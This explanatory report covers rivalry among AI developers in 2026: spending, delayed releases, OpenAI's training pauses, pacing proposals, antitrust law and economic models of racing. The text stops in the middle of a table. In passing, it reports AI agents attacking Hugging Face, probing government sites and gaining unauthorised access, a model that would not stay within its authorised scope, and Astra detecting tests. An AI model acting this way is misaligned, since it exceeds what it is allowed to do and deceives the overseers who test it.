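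Rivalry is easier to see in OpenAI's commitments than in Alphabet's spending, because OpenAI promised to spend far more than its current customers could pay for, while Alphabet increased its spending as its cloud revenue doubled. But Alphabet probably gives its researchers first claim on computing power partly because it fears that Gemini will fall behind its competitors.

### Are the companies building too much?

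In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, 52 percent expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16 percent wanted companies to increase their capital expenditure, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Alphabet's shares fell by about 13 percent after its third-quarter results. Its managers had conceded that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot did not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links, Finance.ua reports.

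The companies say the income is coming. After the report on its missed target, OpenAI said that its revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that AI was still at a very early stage commercially. Meta expects its Muse models to become more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. "We can fund this plan," Jassy said. A PYMNTS Intelligence survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies, conducted between May and July, offers some support. None of them intended to cut their AI budgets, and 73 percent expected to raise them. But the survey did not show that the increases would cover the cost of the new data centres.

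The cost of a mistake depends on what the company has bought. About 65 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. At that share, a $200 billion annual budget would buy equipment that loses about $22 billion in value each year, whether or not anyone uses it. Alphabet can absorb such a loss. Moerdler thinks specialised suppliers with expensive loans are most at risk, since they would still need tenants after the shortage ended.

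If OpenAI had to abandon some of its contracts, its suppliers would try to rent the chips and buildings to others, probably at lower prices. Anthropic and Google already rent capacity from SpaceX, a competitor. Overinvestment could ruin some of the companies that paid for it but make the next large training run cheaper for those that survive.

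## Gemini 4, GPT-6 and the attempts to slow down, 2026

Google and OpenAI both fell behind schedule in 2026. Google missed the date for its next large model and then dropped the model. OpenAI twice stopped part of its training for safety reasons and gave up a version of GPT-6 that it had planned to release in October. Their competitors carried on, so each delay put the two companies at risk of losing customers, staff and investors.

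| 2026 | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Sundar Pichai says the next major model will come in June | |
| July to August | | Pauses some training for two weeks |
| 28 August | | Restarts its largest reinforcement learning run |
| 3 September | | Begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | | Begins a second pause |
| 28 September | | News breaks that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 30 September | Gives Gemini 4 Argon to selected security partners | |
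| 1 October | | Resumes training |
| October | Widens access to Argon | |
| 28 October | Announces Gemini 4 Carbon | |
| November | | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

### The model Google never released

People expected the June model to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, but according to Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026), it never came out. Google kept releasing its smaller, cheaper Flash models instead. Gemini 4 Argon arrived 316 days after Gemini 3 and three months after the end of June, a longer delay than OpenAI's two training pauses combined.

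Mills cites an earlier Axios report that poor morale at Google DeepMind was part of the reason. Before the launch, The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* described Google as having fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Google released nothing at the top of its range for most of the year, even though being behind gave it a strong reason to hurry. Strong rivals may even have lengthened the wait, because customers would have immediately compared a new flagship with Claude and GPT, and Google would have gained little from releasing a weaker model. Google's internal test results for Gemini 3.5 Pro would show whether this was the problem, but they are not public.

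Google first gave Argon to a small group of cybersecurity specialists and took part in the American government's voluntary testing programme. It said Argon beat GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that some employees had found the model's performance lacking, a claim Google called inaccurate. Developers outside the first group got access in October.

Carbon came four weeks after Argon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), it scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. Google again gave security specialists access first and said it wanted to improve the model's safeguards before giving it to developers.

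This kind of release keeps a model's hacking abilities away from most people for a while and lets a company claim the top score before it has enough chips to serve everyone. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer the versions of their models that are best at hacking only to vetted users. All three have therefore accepted a limit on sales without a formal agreement, though it doesn't stop any of them from training the next model.

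### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI paused work after several incidents. Its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, other agents probed government websites, and a research model gained limited internet access in September.

The narrowest pause, which came before two broader ones, covered a single model. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described new kinds of failure in a model that a few employees were using for long tasks. Existing tests had not caught these failures, so OpenAI suspended access to the model and used them to design better tests.

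| | Summer pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | 11 days |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models, where these involved tools |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | Customer products; OpenAI released another model on 29 September |

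OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) give the details of the summer pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the September pause, and Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026) describes its scope. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the September pause was the second in three months.

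Reinforcement learning often involves tools that let a model affect other computers, while pre-training doesn't. OpenAI's August post mentions no interruption to pre-training, and when training resumed in October, the company said it was restarting reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. Pre-training may therefore have kept much of its computing power busy throughout. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company shifted resources towards safety.

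OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. A rough upper limit for the idle chips is possible. If the summer pause had stopped 100,000 GPUs, the number OpenAI used for Astra, for the full two weeks at $3 an hour, it would have cost

100,000 × 14 × 24 × $3 ≈ $100 million

That is about 0.2 percent of OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026, and the true figure is probably lower because OpenAI could use the chips for other work. The monitoring OpenAI introduced may cost more over time because, unlike a pause, it continues for as long as the models run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

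The larger risk was losing time. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it had published no earlier launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long customers waited. *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that such pauses mean little if OpenAI can train most of the next model within a week. This is a fair reason not to count a two-week pause as a slowdown of the whole field. But OpenAI's narrower aim was to repair its defences before continuing, and a short pause can be enough for that.

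It is less clear whether the repairs were good enough. OpenAI reported that it had found and fixed weaknesses before it resumed training on 1 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. tbreak reports that Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, described what OpenAI published in August as "safety by press release" and questioned whether a company's own promises can work if no government supervises them.

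### Releasing Astra and shelving its successor

Astra came out between the two pauses. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was its first to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release and at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. It justified the release by the benefits to users and to people who defend computer systems, and did not mention competitors.

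The best evidence for that judgement is a set of tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach off-limits systems in 56 percent of them, and Astra never did. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, objects that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. A model may behave better when it detects a test, so Astra's perfect result is less reassuring than it looks. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

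In late September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). This is stronger evidence of restraint than either pause, because OpenAI gave up a product that was almost ready to sell when Google was about to launch Gemini 4 and investors were watching OpenAI's revenue.

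In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced a new flagship that cost developers 20 percent less per token than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The company claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on one test of professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach the "high" level for speeding up AI development. If so, OpenAI was selling a more capable model about a month after the planned release date of the one it had judged unsafe. The replacement may well have been safer, but the delay was short.

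OpenAI also indicated which competitor it had in mind by choosing Claude for that comparison. In May, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) had called the race between OpenAI and Anthropic the most pivotal in the industry. Google was probably not OpenAI's main worry for most of 2026, though it was back at the top of one ranking by the end of October.

### Did anyone slow down with OpenAI?

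Days before OpenAI announced its summer pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had just published. Axios wrote in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that both companies were delaying some releases but "neither is stopping". On 31 August Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had found unauthorised access by its own models, which gave it a reason to act apart from OpenAI's pause.

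PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described Meta as speeding up during the same weeks. The contrast was sharper in September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's second pause began and Google introduced Argon the day before it ended. Neither company waited for OpenAI, but both must have prepared their models long before the pause, so neither launch was an attempt to exploit it.

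Competition can favour caution. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause OpenAI would have lost even more researchers. Several senior safety staff had already left, and they could easily find work at a competitor. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public, and another serious incident could have frightened investors. Freedman still expected market pressure to affect how long efforts to slow down would last.

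### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Both companies have safety policies that take competitors' actions into account. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

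This is reasonable only for risks that depend on which model a user chooses. If anyone can already get dangerous instructions from a competitor's unprotected model, OpenAI's refusal to give them protects almost nobody and inconveniences its customers. The argument doesn't apply to the risk that a model will act against its developer's wishes, because a second badly controlled model adds to the danger from the first.

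Rodriguez paraphrases the clause as permission to cut corners once someone else has. This paraphrase leaves out OpenAI's conditions, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing if a careful rival came close to building AGI, whereas the 2025 clause lets it relax its own precautions if a careless rival gets ahead. OpenAI has given no public sign of using the clause, and in August it said it would revise the framework.

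Anthropic had made a firmer promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy so that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Transformer covered the change in *The end of voluntary pauses*, and Semafor did so in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The usual argument for such a condition is that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones will take its customers and influence, and the public may end up no safer.

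However, the condition removes the promise when it would matter most. If several companies are close together, each is tempted to save time on safety, but none has a significant lead. In the autumn of 2026, only two points on the Intelligence Index separated the best models of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. By that measure, Anthropic's policy would not have required it to pause, no matter what it found in its tests. Anthropic told Axios that its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed and that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause.

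These policies set a minimum, and OpenAI exceeded its own when it held back while others continued. But both clauses can loosen a company's obligations when a competitor is careless, and neither tightens them when a competitor shows restraint. A promise to pause if the others did would be just as conditional, and it would give each company a reason to make the promise first.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

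In late July, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter. According to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the signers asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the letter, which was easy because it did not yet call for anyone to slow down.

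Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and that safety research was not keeping up. He did not want a halt, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* stresses, but enough time to test and safeguard each model before a company releases it or uses it to train the next. He proposed three steps:

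1. AI companies give independent evaluators permanent access to their internal systems, much like that of employees.
2. Developers in the United States and other democracies coordinate the pace of development.
3. Governments coordinate internationally, eventually including China.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what others did. Altman agreed the same day that OpenAI would match it, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Hassabis and Musk endorsed versions of the proposal within hours, and Miller (2026) lists them with Altman in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Three days later, however, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and said that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed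 Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Zuckerberg's position has some logic, since each company knows its own models best and can hold back those that need more work. But if a competitor gains customers during each delay, companies will tend to delay less than they should. Evaluators could reveal that a company had skipped a test, but they would not remove its reason for skipping it. To remove that reason, Amodei wanted regulation that would hold all American frontier developers to a common rule, including those unwilling to cooperate. The companies' individual promises have not created such a rule.

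Critics doubted his motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial pressure could cause a race to the bottom but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf did not think the industry should regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that expensive rules would protect established companies from newcomers, and that Anthropic was too close to its evaluators. It reported that Anthropic would pay one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

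An evaluator that earns this much from a company may hesitate to displease it, which is a good reason for someone other than the company to choose and pay the evaluators. Whether the rules would burden newcomers depends on who they cover. Second Thoughts counted only five companies that had been able to spend the billions needed for a leading model. A rule that applied only to companies spending that much would not burden a small start-up, but one that covered every developer might.

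Governments were less enthusiastic than the companies about slowing down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes President Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins" and the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back China. Participants in ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *ModelTalk* asked whether Chinese developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot would slow down too, and thought no arrangement would survive without legislation.

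On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord*, 2026). Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee. The accord is voluntary, and the published accounts mention no limit on the pace of development. It could make safety work more consistent between companies, but it does not specify when any of them should stop development.

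### What competition law allows

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver because American law makes his second step risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court may treat competitors who agree to produce less, or to improve their products more slowly, much like competitors who fix prices. According to Holland & Knight, an agreement between AI developers to pace their work could be treated this way. A good purpose may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

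A company that pauses alone avoids this legal risk because it has made no agreement with anyone. It can also publish its reasons and let competitors draw their own conclusions. OpenAI was free to pause, but it could have faced legal trouble if it had first asked Google and Anthropic to do the same. The law discourages companies from promising to hold back because the others do, even though such a promise would make waiting less of a competitive disadvantage.

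Holland & Knight writes that existing exceptions offer only partial protection. One, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, reduces the legal risk when competitors do research together. That might help companies develop shared safety tests, but it is a weaker defence for a joint decision to train smaller models. The firm recommends involving the government and possibly passing a new law. It also warns of other problems, including private lawsuits and directors' duties to shareholders.

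An American waiver would not resolve the legal question abroad. Constantin notes that Europe, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all do business, has no equivalent authority for Amodei to ask. Regulation would be simpler in this respect, because a company that obeys a legal limit doesn't need an agreement with its competitors.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and set out how to organise safety talks in the meantime. Companies might well use such talks to discuss prices, customers or launch dates. A narrow waiver could reduce that risk by allowing discussion only of named safety limits, with officials present and a public record. The companies' request would be easier to trust if they accepted conditions like these.

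### A shared measure of progress

Any joint limit needs a way to tell when a company has reached it. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He suggested measuring how well a model predicts text after pre-training. The measure is the loss used in scaling laws, also called log-perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens it is

L = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

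where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, e^(−L) is the typical probability the model gives to the right token. The table applies this to OpenAI's figures, which it measured mainly on its own computer code.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Ability OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
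| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | New results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large new abilities, and Pachocki writes that nobody could know in advance which would appear at which level. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and stay above it until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor a model's reasoning. They could then set another limit.

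A limit on training compute would be easier to understand, but a company could get around it by finding a more efficient method. A limit on log-perplexity would apply no matter how the company improved its model. A member of METR's staff, writing in a personal capacity, made this point in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a newsletter roundup of reactions to the essay.

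The measure covers only pre-training, although reasoning methods have greatly improved models without lowering their loss. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. A developer that reached the limit could keep improving its model through post-training. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and test on different data, so a score of 0.7 at OpenAI may not be equivalent to 0.7 at Google. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that even the shape of OpenAI's chart may partly reflect how the company took its measurements.

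Pachocki acknowledged most of these problems. He also admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress, but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing the figures. In 2023 OpenAI had cited competition as a reason for keeping GPT-4's details secret.

The choice of limit would affect the companies unequally. If they set it just beyond the best current model, the leader would have to stop first and the others could catch up. If they set it at the level the leader had already reached, the others could still improve but could not overtake it. Each company would therefore have reason to argue for the limit that suited it. Pachocki did not propose a specific limit, and Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) noted when the essay appeared that the companies had no binding agreement. They would also need to trust one another's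 scores. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who could check their scores, but a developer that had admitted none would be reporting its own scores without that check.

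## How much speed rivalry adds: trend data, a formal model and an experiment

The companies that asked for a common rule in 2026 assumed that competition was making them develop AI faster than they otherwise would. Nobody can measure this directly, because there is no AI industry without competition to compare with. The simplest indirect test is whether development sped up when competition intensified.

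### Did training runs grow faster after ChatGPT?

ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 is a natural place to divide the trend data, because Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had all announced chatbots within four months. If this rivalry had accelerated scaling, training compute should have grown faster after the launch.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate for frontier language models since 2020 of five times a year, with a 90 percent range of four to six times. Epoch AI doesn't publish separate rates for before and after ChatGPT, but its estimates for the largest known training runs allow a rough comparison.

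| Period | First and last model | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to March 2023 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 4.4 times a year |
| March 2023 to February 2025 | GPT-4 to Grok-3 | 5.0 times a year |
| March 2023 to July 2025 | GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 3.9 times a year |

GPT-4 marks the end of the earlier period because OpenAI had finished training it three months before ChatGPT came out. Growth in training compute does not appear to have accelerated after that. It was slightly faster or slightly slower than before, depending on which of xAI's two models is the endpoint. If GPT-6 Astra used 10^27 FLOP, which is only a guess based on a four-month run, training compute has grown about threefold a year on average since GPT-4.

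However, steady growth in training compute takes more and more money. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5 times a year and that a dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Together these give

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2 times as much compute a year

so most of the growth comes from companies paying more. A company with no serious competitor might have stopped doing this at some point, and the trend would then have flattened. Rivalry could therefore have kept the growth going without making it any faster. The trend can't confirm or rule this out, because OpenAI and Google were already competing when it began.

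ChatGPT's effect is easier to see in chip sales. The computing power that companies added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, compared with about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI connects the surge with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and with Nvidia's new H100 chip. But ChatGPT alarmed Google and revealed many willing customers at the same time, and companies needed chips for both reasons. More recent spending is just as ambiguous. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic could be chasing OpenAI or gaining customers faster.

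### Why models improved faster from 2024

Models did start to improve faster, though not right after ChatGPT. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* identifies the 17 models that set a new record among 149 from December 2021 to December 2025, and fits two straight lines to their scores, with the data determining the date where the lines meet. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date, 8 April 2024, and by 15.5 points per year after it.

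Both the date and the size of the change are uncertain. The 90 percent range for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. Two lines beat a single line in 80 to 90 percent of random resamples of the data, depending on the statistical criterion. The researchers didn't test a smooth exponential curve, which might fit the same data without any sudden change.

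Epoch AI points out that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, after the whole estimated range for the break. They raised the record from 130 points to more than 136 in one day. The mismatch in dates is less of a problem than it seems, because the trend is fitted with two lines that have to meet, and these can only approximate a sudden jump if the steeper line starts before it.

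Later data also point to the new method. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without the new reasoning training, according to Epoch AI. But the two rates cover different periods, since the slower one is based on record-setting models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In the last five months of that period, the best score without reasoning training rose by almost five points, a rate of about 12 a year. Five months is too short to establish a trend, but something, possibly competition, could have sped up both kinds of model. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, "seemingly driven by reasoning models".

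Competition may have helped the method spread. The Chinese company DeepSeek and Google both released reasoning models in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's, and Anthropic followed in February. Competition might also have led OpenAI to develop the method, but we can't tell that from scores. Another possible reason for the speed is that AI now does part of the research. In November 2026 METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to a summary by Globaia, which adds that the public has to rely heavily on METR's judgement for this estimate.

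Epoch AI's scores also show how often the lead changed. GPT-4 held the top score for almost a year after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, a new model took first place 17 times, or about once every seven or eight weeks, and the lead passed from one company to another nine times.

| Company | Days in the lead, 29 February 2024 to 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 668 |
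| Anthropic | 124 |
| Google | 39 |

Google held first place only twice, for 16 days with Gemini 2.5 Pro and for 23 days with Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI took it back both times. Many of the score differences are smaller than their uncertainty, so some of the changes in first place may not be real. But a company that expects to lose first place within weeks has an obvious reason to release its next model soon. Leads may also be short because post-training lets a developer produce an improved model every few months, with or without a rival. In eight of the 17 changes, OpenAI replaced its own model.

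### A prize for the winner and a danger for everyone

An economic model can show what companies would do without rivals, which the trends can't, but only for imaginary companies whose motives the economist has chosen. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three AI developers during what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when an AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Because the model describes a possible future race, it can't explain the launches of 2022 to 2026.

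Each developer makes one decision, the share of its computing power to spend on capability research, which trains stronger models. It keeps this share constant for the whole period. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. Each developer tries to maximise

e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*Πp* + *B*)

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens. *H* is the total danger accumulated by all three developers, because a catastrophe at one ruins them all. The second factor reduces the value of success by *r*, a quarter of a percent, for each month the developer takes to reach the end of the period, *T*. In the brackets, *B* is what the developer is worth whether or not it wins *Π*, a commercial prize for the market leader, and *p* is its chance of winning that prize. Arriving before the others raises this chance, from a third when all three are level to 55 percent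 for a developer one year ahead of two level rivals.

Slower research lowers the danger in this model because it gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability. A developer keeps slowing down as long as another month of delay removes enough danger to be worth the cost. For a racing developer, the danger removed per month has to be at least

3 × 0.25% + 2 × 7.5% × 0.5 = 8.25%

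The first term is the loss from a month's delay, tripled because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. The second term comes from the prize, which makes up half of what the industry stands to gain. Each developer has two rivals, and each month's lead improves its odds against either of them by about 7.5 percent. If a common rule sets the same research share for everyone, no developer can get ahead and the companies together bear all the danger, so the threshold is only 0.25 percent. Racing developers therefore refuse many delays that all three would be better off accepting.

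To turn a research share into an arrival date, Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. With his numbers, a developer that spends *x* percent of its compute on capability research arrives after *T* months, where

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At 50 percent this gives 18 months. If the developer halves its share to 25 percent,

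2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.414 × 1.828 = 3.586

and *T* is 12 × log₂ 3.586, or 22.1 months. Halving the research share delays arrival by only four months, partly because the pace falls by less than half and partly because a slower developer gets to use more of the chips that arrive later.

The table gives the main results for different numbers of competitors and different rules.

| Situation | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
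|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One developer restraining itself reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, as the common rule would require, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. By the arrival formula, they then finish after about 20 months instead of 18. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is only 27 percent of the one the common rule would bring. The developer would have to almost stop its research for years, whereas OpenAI's pauses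 in 2026 lasted for days or weeks. Gan also doesn't expect the White House accord to slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

Gan finds one other way to remove the incentive to race, which is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and in the model they would slow down to the pace of the common rule. Frontier developers have become less open since OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details. Gan notes that real publications come with delays, that companies would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read the findings too.

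### What the 69 months depend on

The research share in the last row of the table is so low that it's worth checking. Putting 69 months into the arrival formula gives

√(50/*x*) = (2^(69/12) − 1) / 1.828 ≈ 28.9

so *x* is 50/28.9², or 0.06 percent. A company with 100,000 chips would use 60 of them for capability research. The headline comparison of 18 and 69 months is therefore between an all-out race and something close to a halt, and a rule of that kind would be much harder to agree on than one that merely slowed things down. The version that allows at most a year's delay is more like what Amodei and others have proposed, and it leaves the probability of catastrophe at 47 percent.

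Even 60 chips would grow into a large number, because the model assumes that total compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do. After 69 months a company would have nearly 3,000 times as many chips as at the start, or the equivalent in newer ones. Investors would probably not pay for this if models had almost stopped improving. If they didn't, the same research share would take far longer than 69 months to reach the end.

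The starting numbers are assumptions too. The 18 months and the 75 percent probability of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as an illustrative scenario. He also imposed the 50 percent research share. He adjusted the strength of the contest until racing developers chose that share, instead of deriving it from evidence about the prize. The share isn't absurd, since research and training took almost three quarters of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024. But the model assumes that companies race, so it can't be used as evidence that they do. It can only show how strong the contest would have to be to make them race at that speed.

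The results depend heavily on the assumed danger. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, and again set the model so that racing developers choose a research share of 50 percent and finish in 18 months. The figures of 48 and 33 months below follow from his research shares and the arrival formula.

| | 75% danger at full speed | 25% danger at full speed |
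|---|---|---|
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Takeoff under a common rule | 69 months | about 48 months |
| Probability of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Takeoff if speed doesn't affect the prize | 55 months | about 33 months |
| Part of the extra danger that the contest explains | 65% | 44% |

The last row averages two calculations, one for each order of removing two factors: the contest for the prize and each developer's disregard for most of the danger it causes. The order matters because each factor makes the other worse. In the 75 percent case, the contest explains 91 percent of the extra danger if it is removed first and only 39 percent if it is removed second. When the danger is lower, the contest matters less and the common rule achieves less, although 48 months is still far more than 18.

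If the danger is below about 12 percent, the explanation fails. Impatience and indifference to the others' losses would then be enough to push developers beyond a 50 percent research share, even if speed did not improve their chances of winning the prize. Surveys of AI researchers have found median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the figure should be higher for his model, because it covers only a takeoff at full speed. Still, someone who thinks the danger is low has little reason to accept that the contest for market leadership is what makes companies hurry.

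How much a common rule slows development also depends on the length of the takeoff. If racing developers needed 36 months instead of 18, the rule would stretch the takeoff to 84 months, which is 2.3 times as long rather than almost four times. The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff, which could encourage a company to use more of its chips to serve customers, or to improve its AI model faster so that it can charge more.

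*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is an earlier model of a race in which teams choose how many safety precautions to take, and precautions slow them down. When finishing first is very valuable, each team has a reason to take fewer precautions, and adding teams can increase the danger. Gan fixes his developers' safety effort, so they compete only through the share of compute they devote to research. The earlier model is more relevant to how long OpenAI tested GPT-4o, and Gan's to how many chips a company takes away from its customers for research.

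The models also seem to conflict on openness. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, while in Gan's model publishing everything ends the race. The results differ because publishing everything also reveals methods. A team that learns a rival is slightly ahead has a reason to hurry, unless it also receives the rival's methods and so catches up.

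### An experiment with pairs of people

Both models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how real people behave. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more.

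| A player's choice | Points if the rival chose Safe | Points if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
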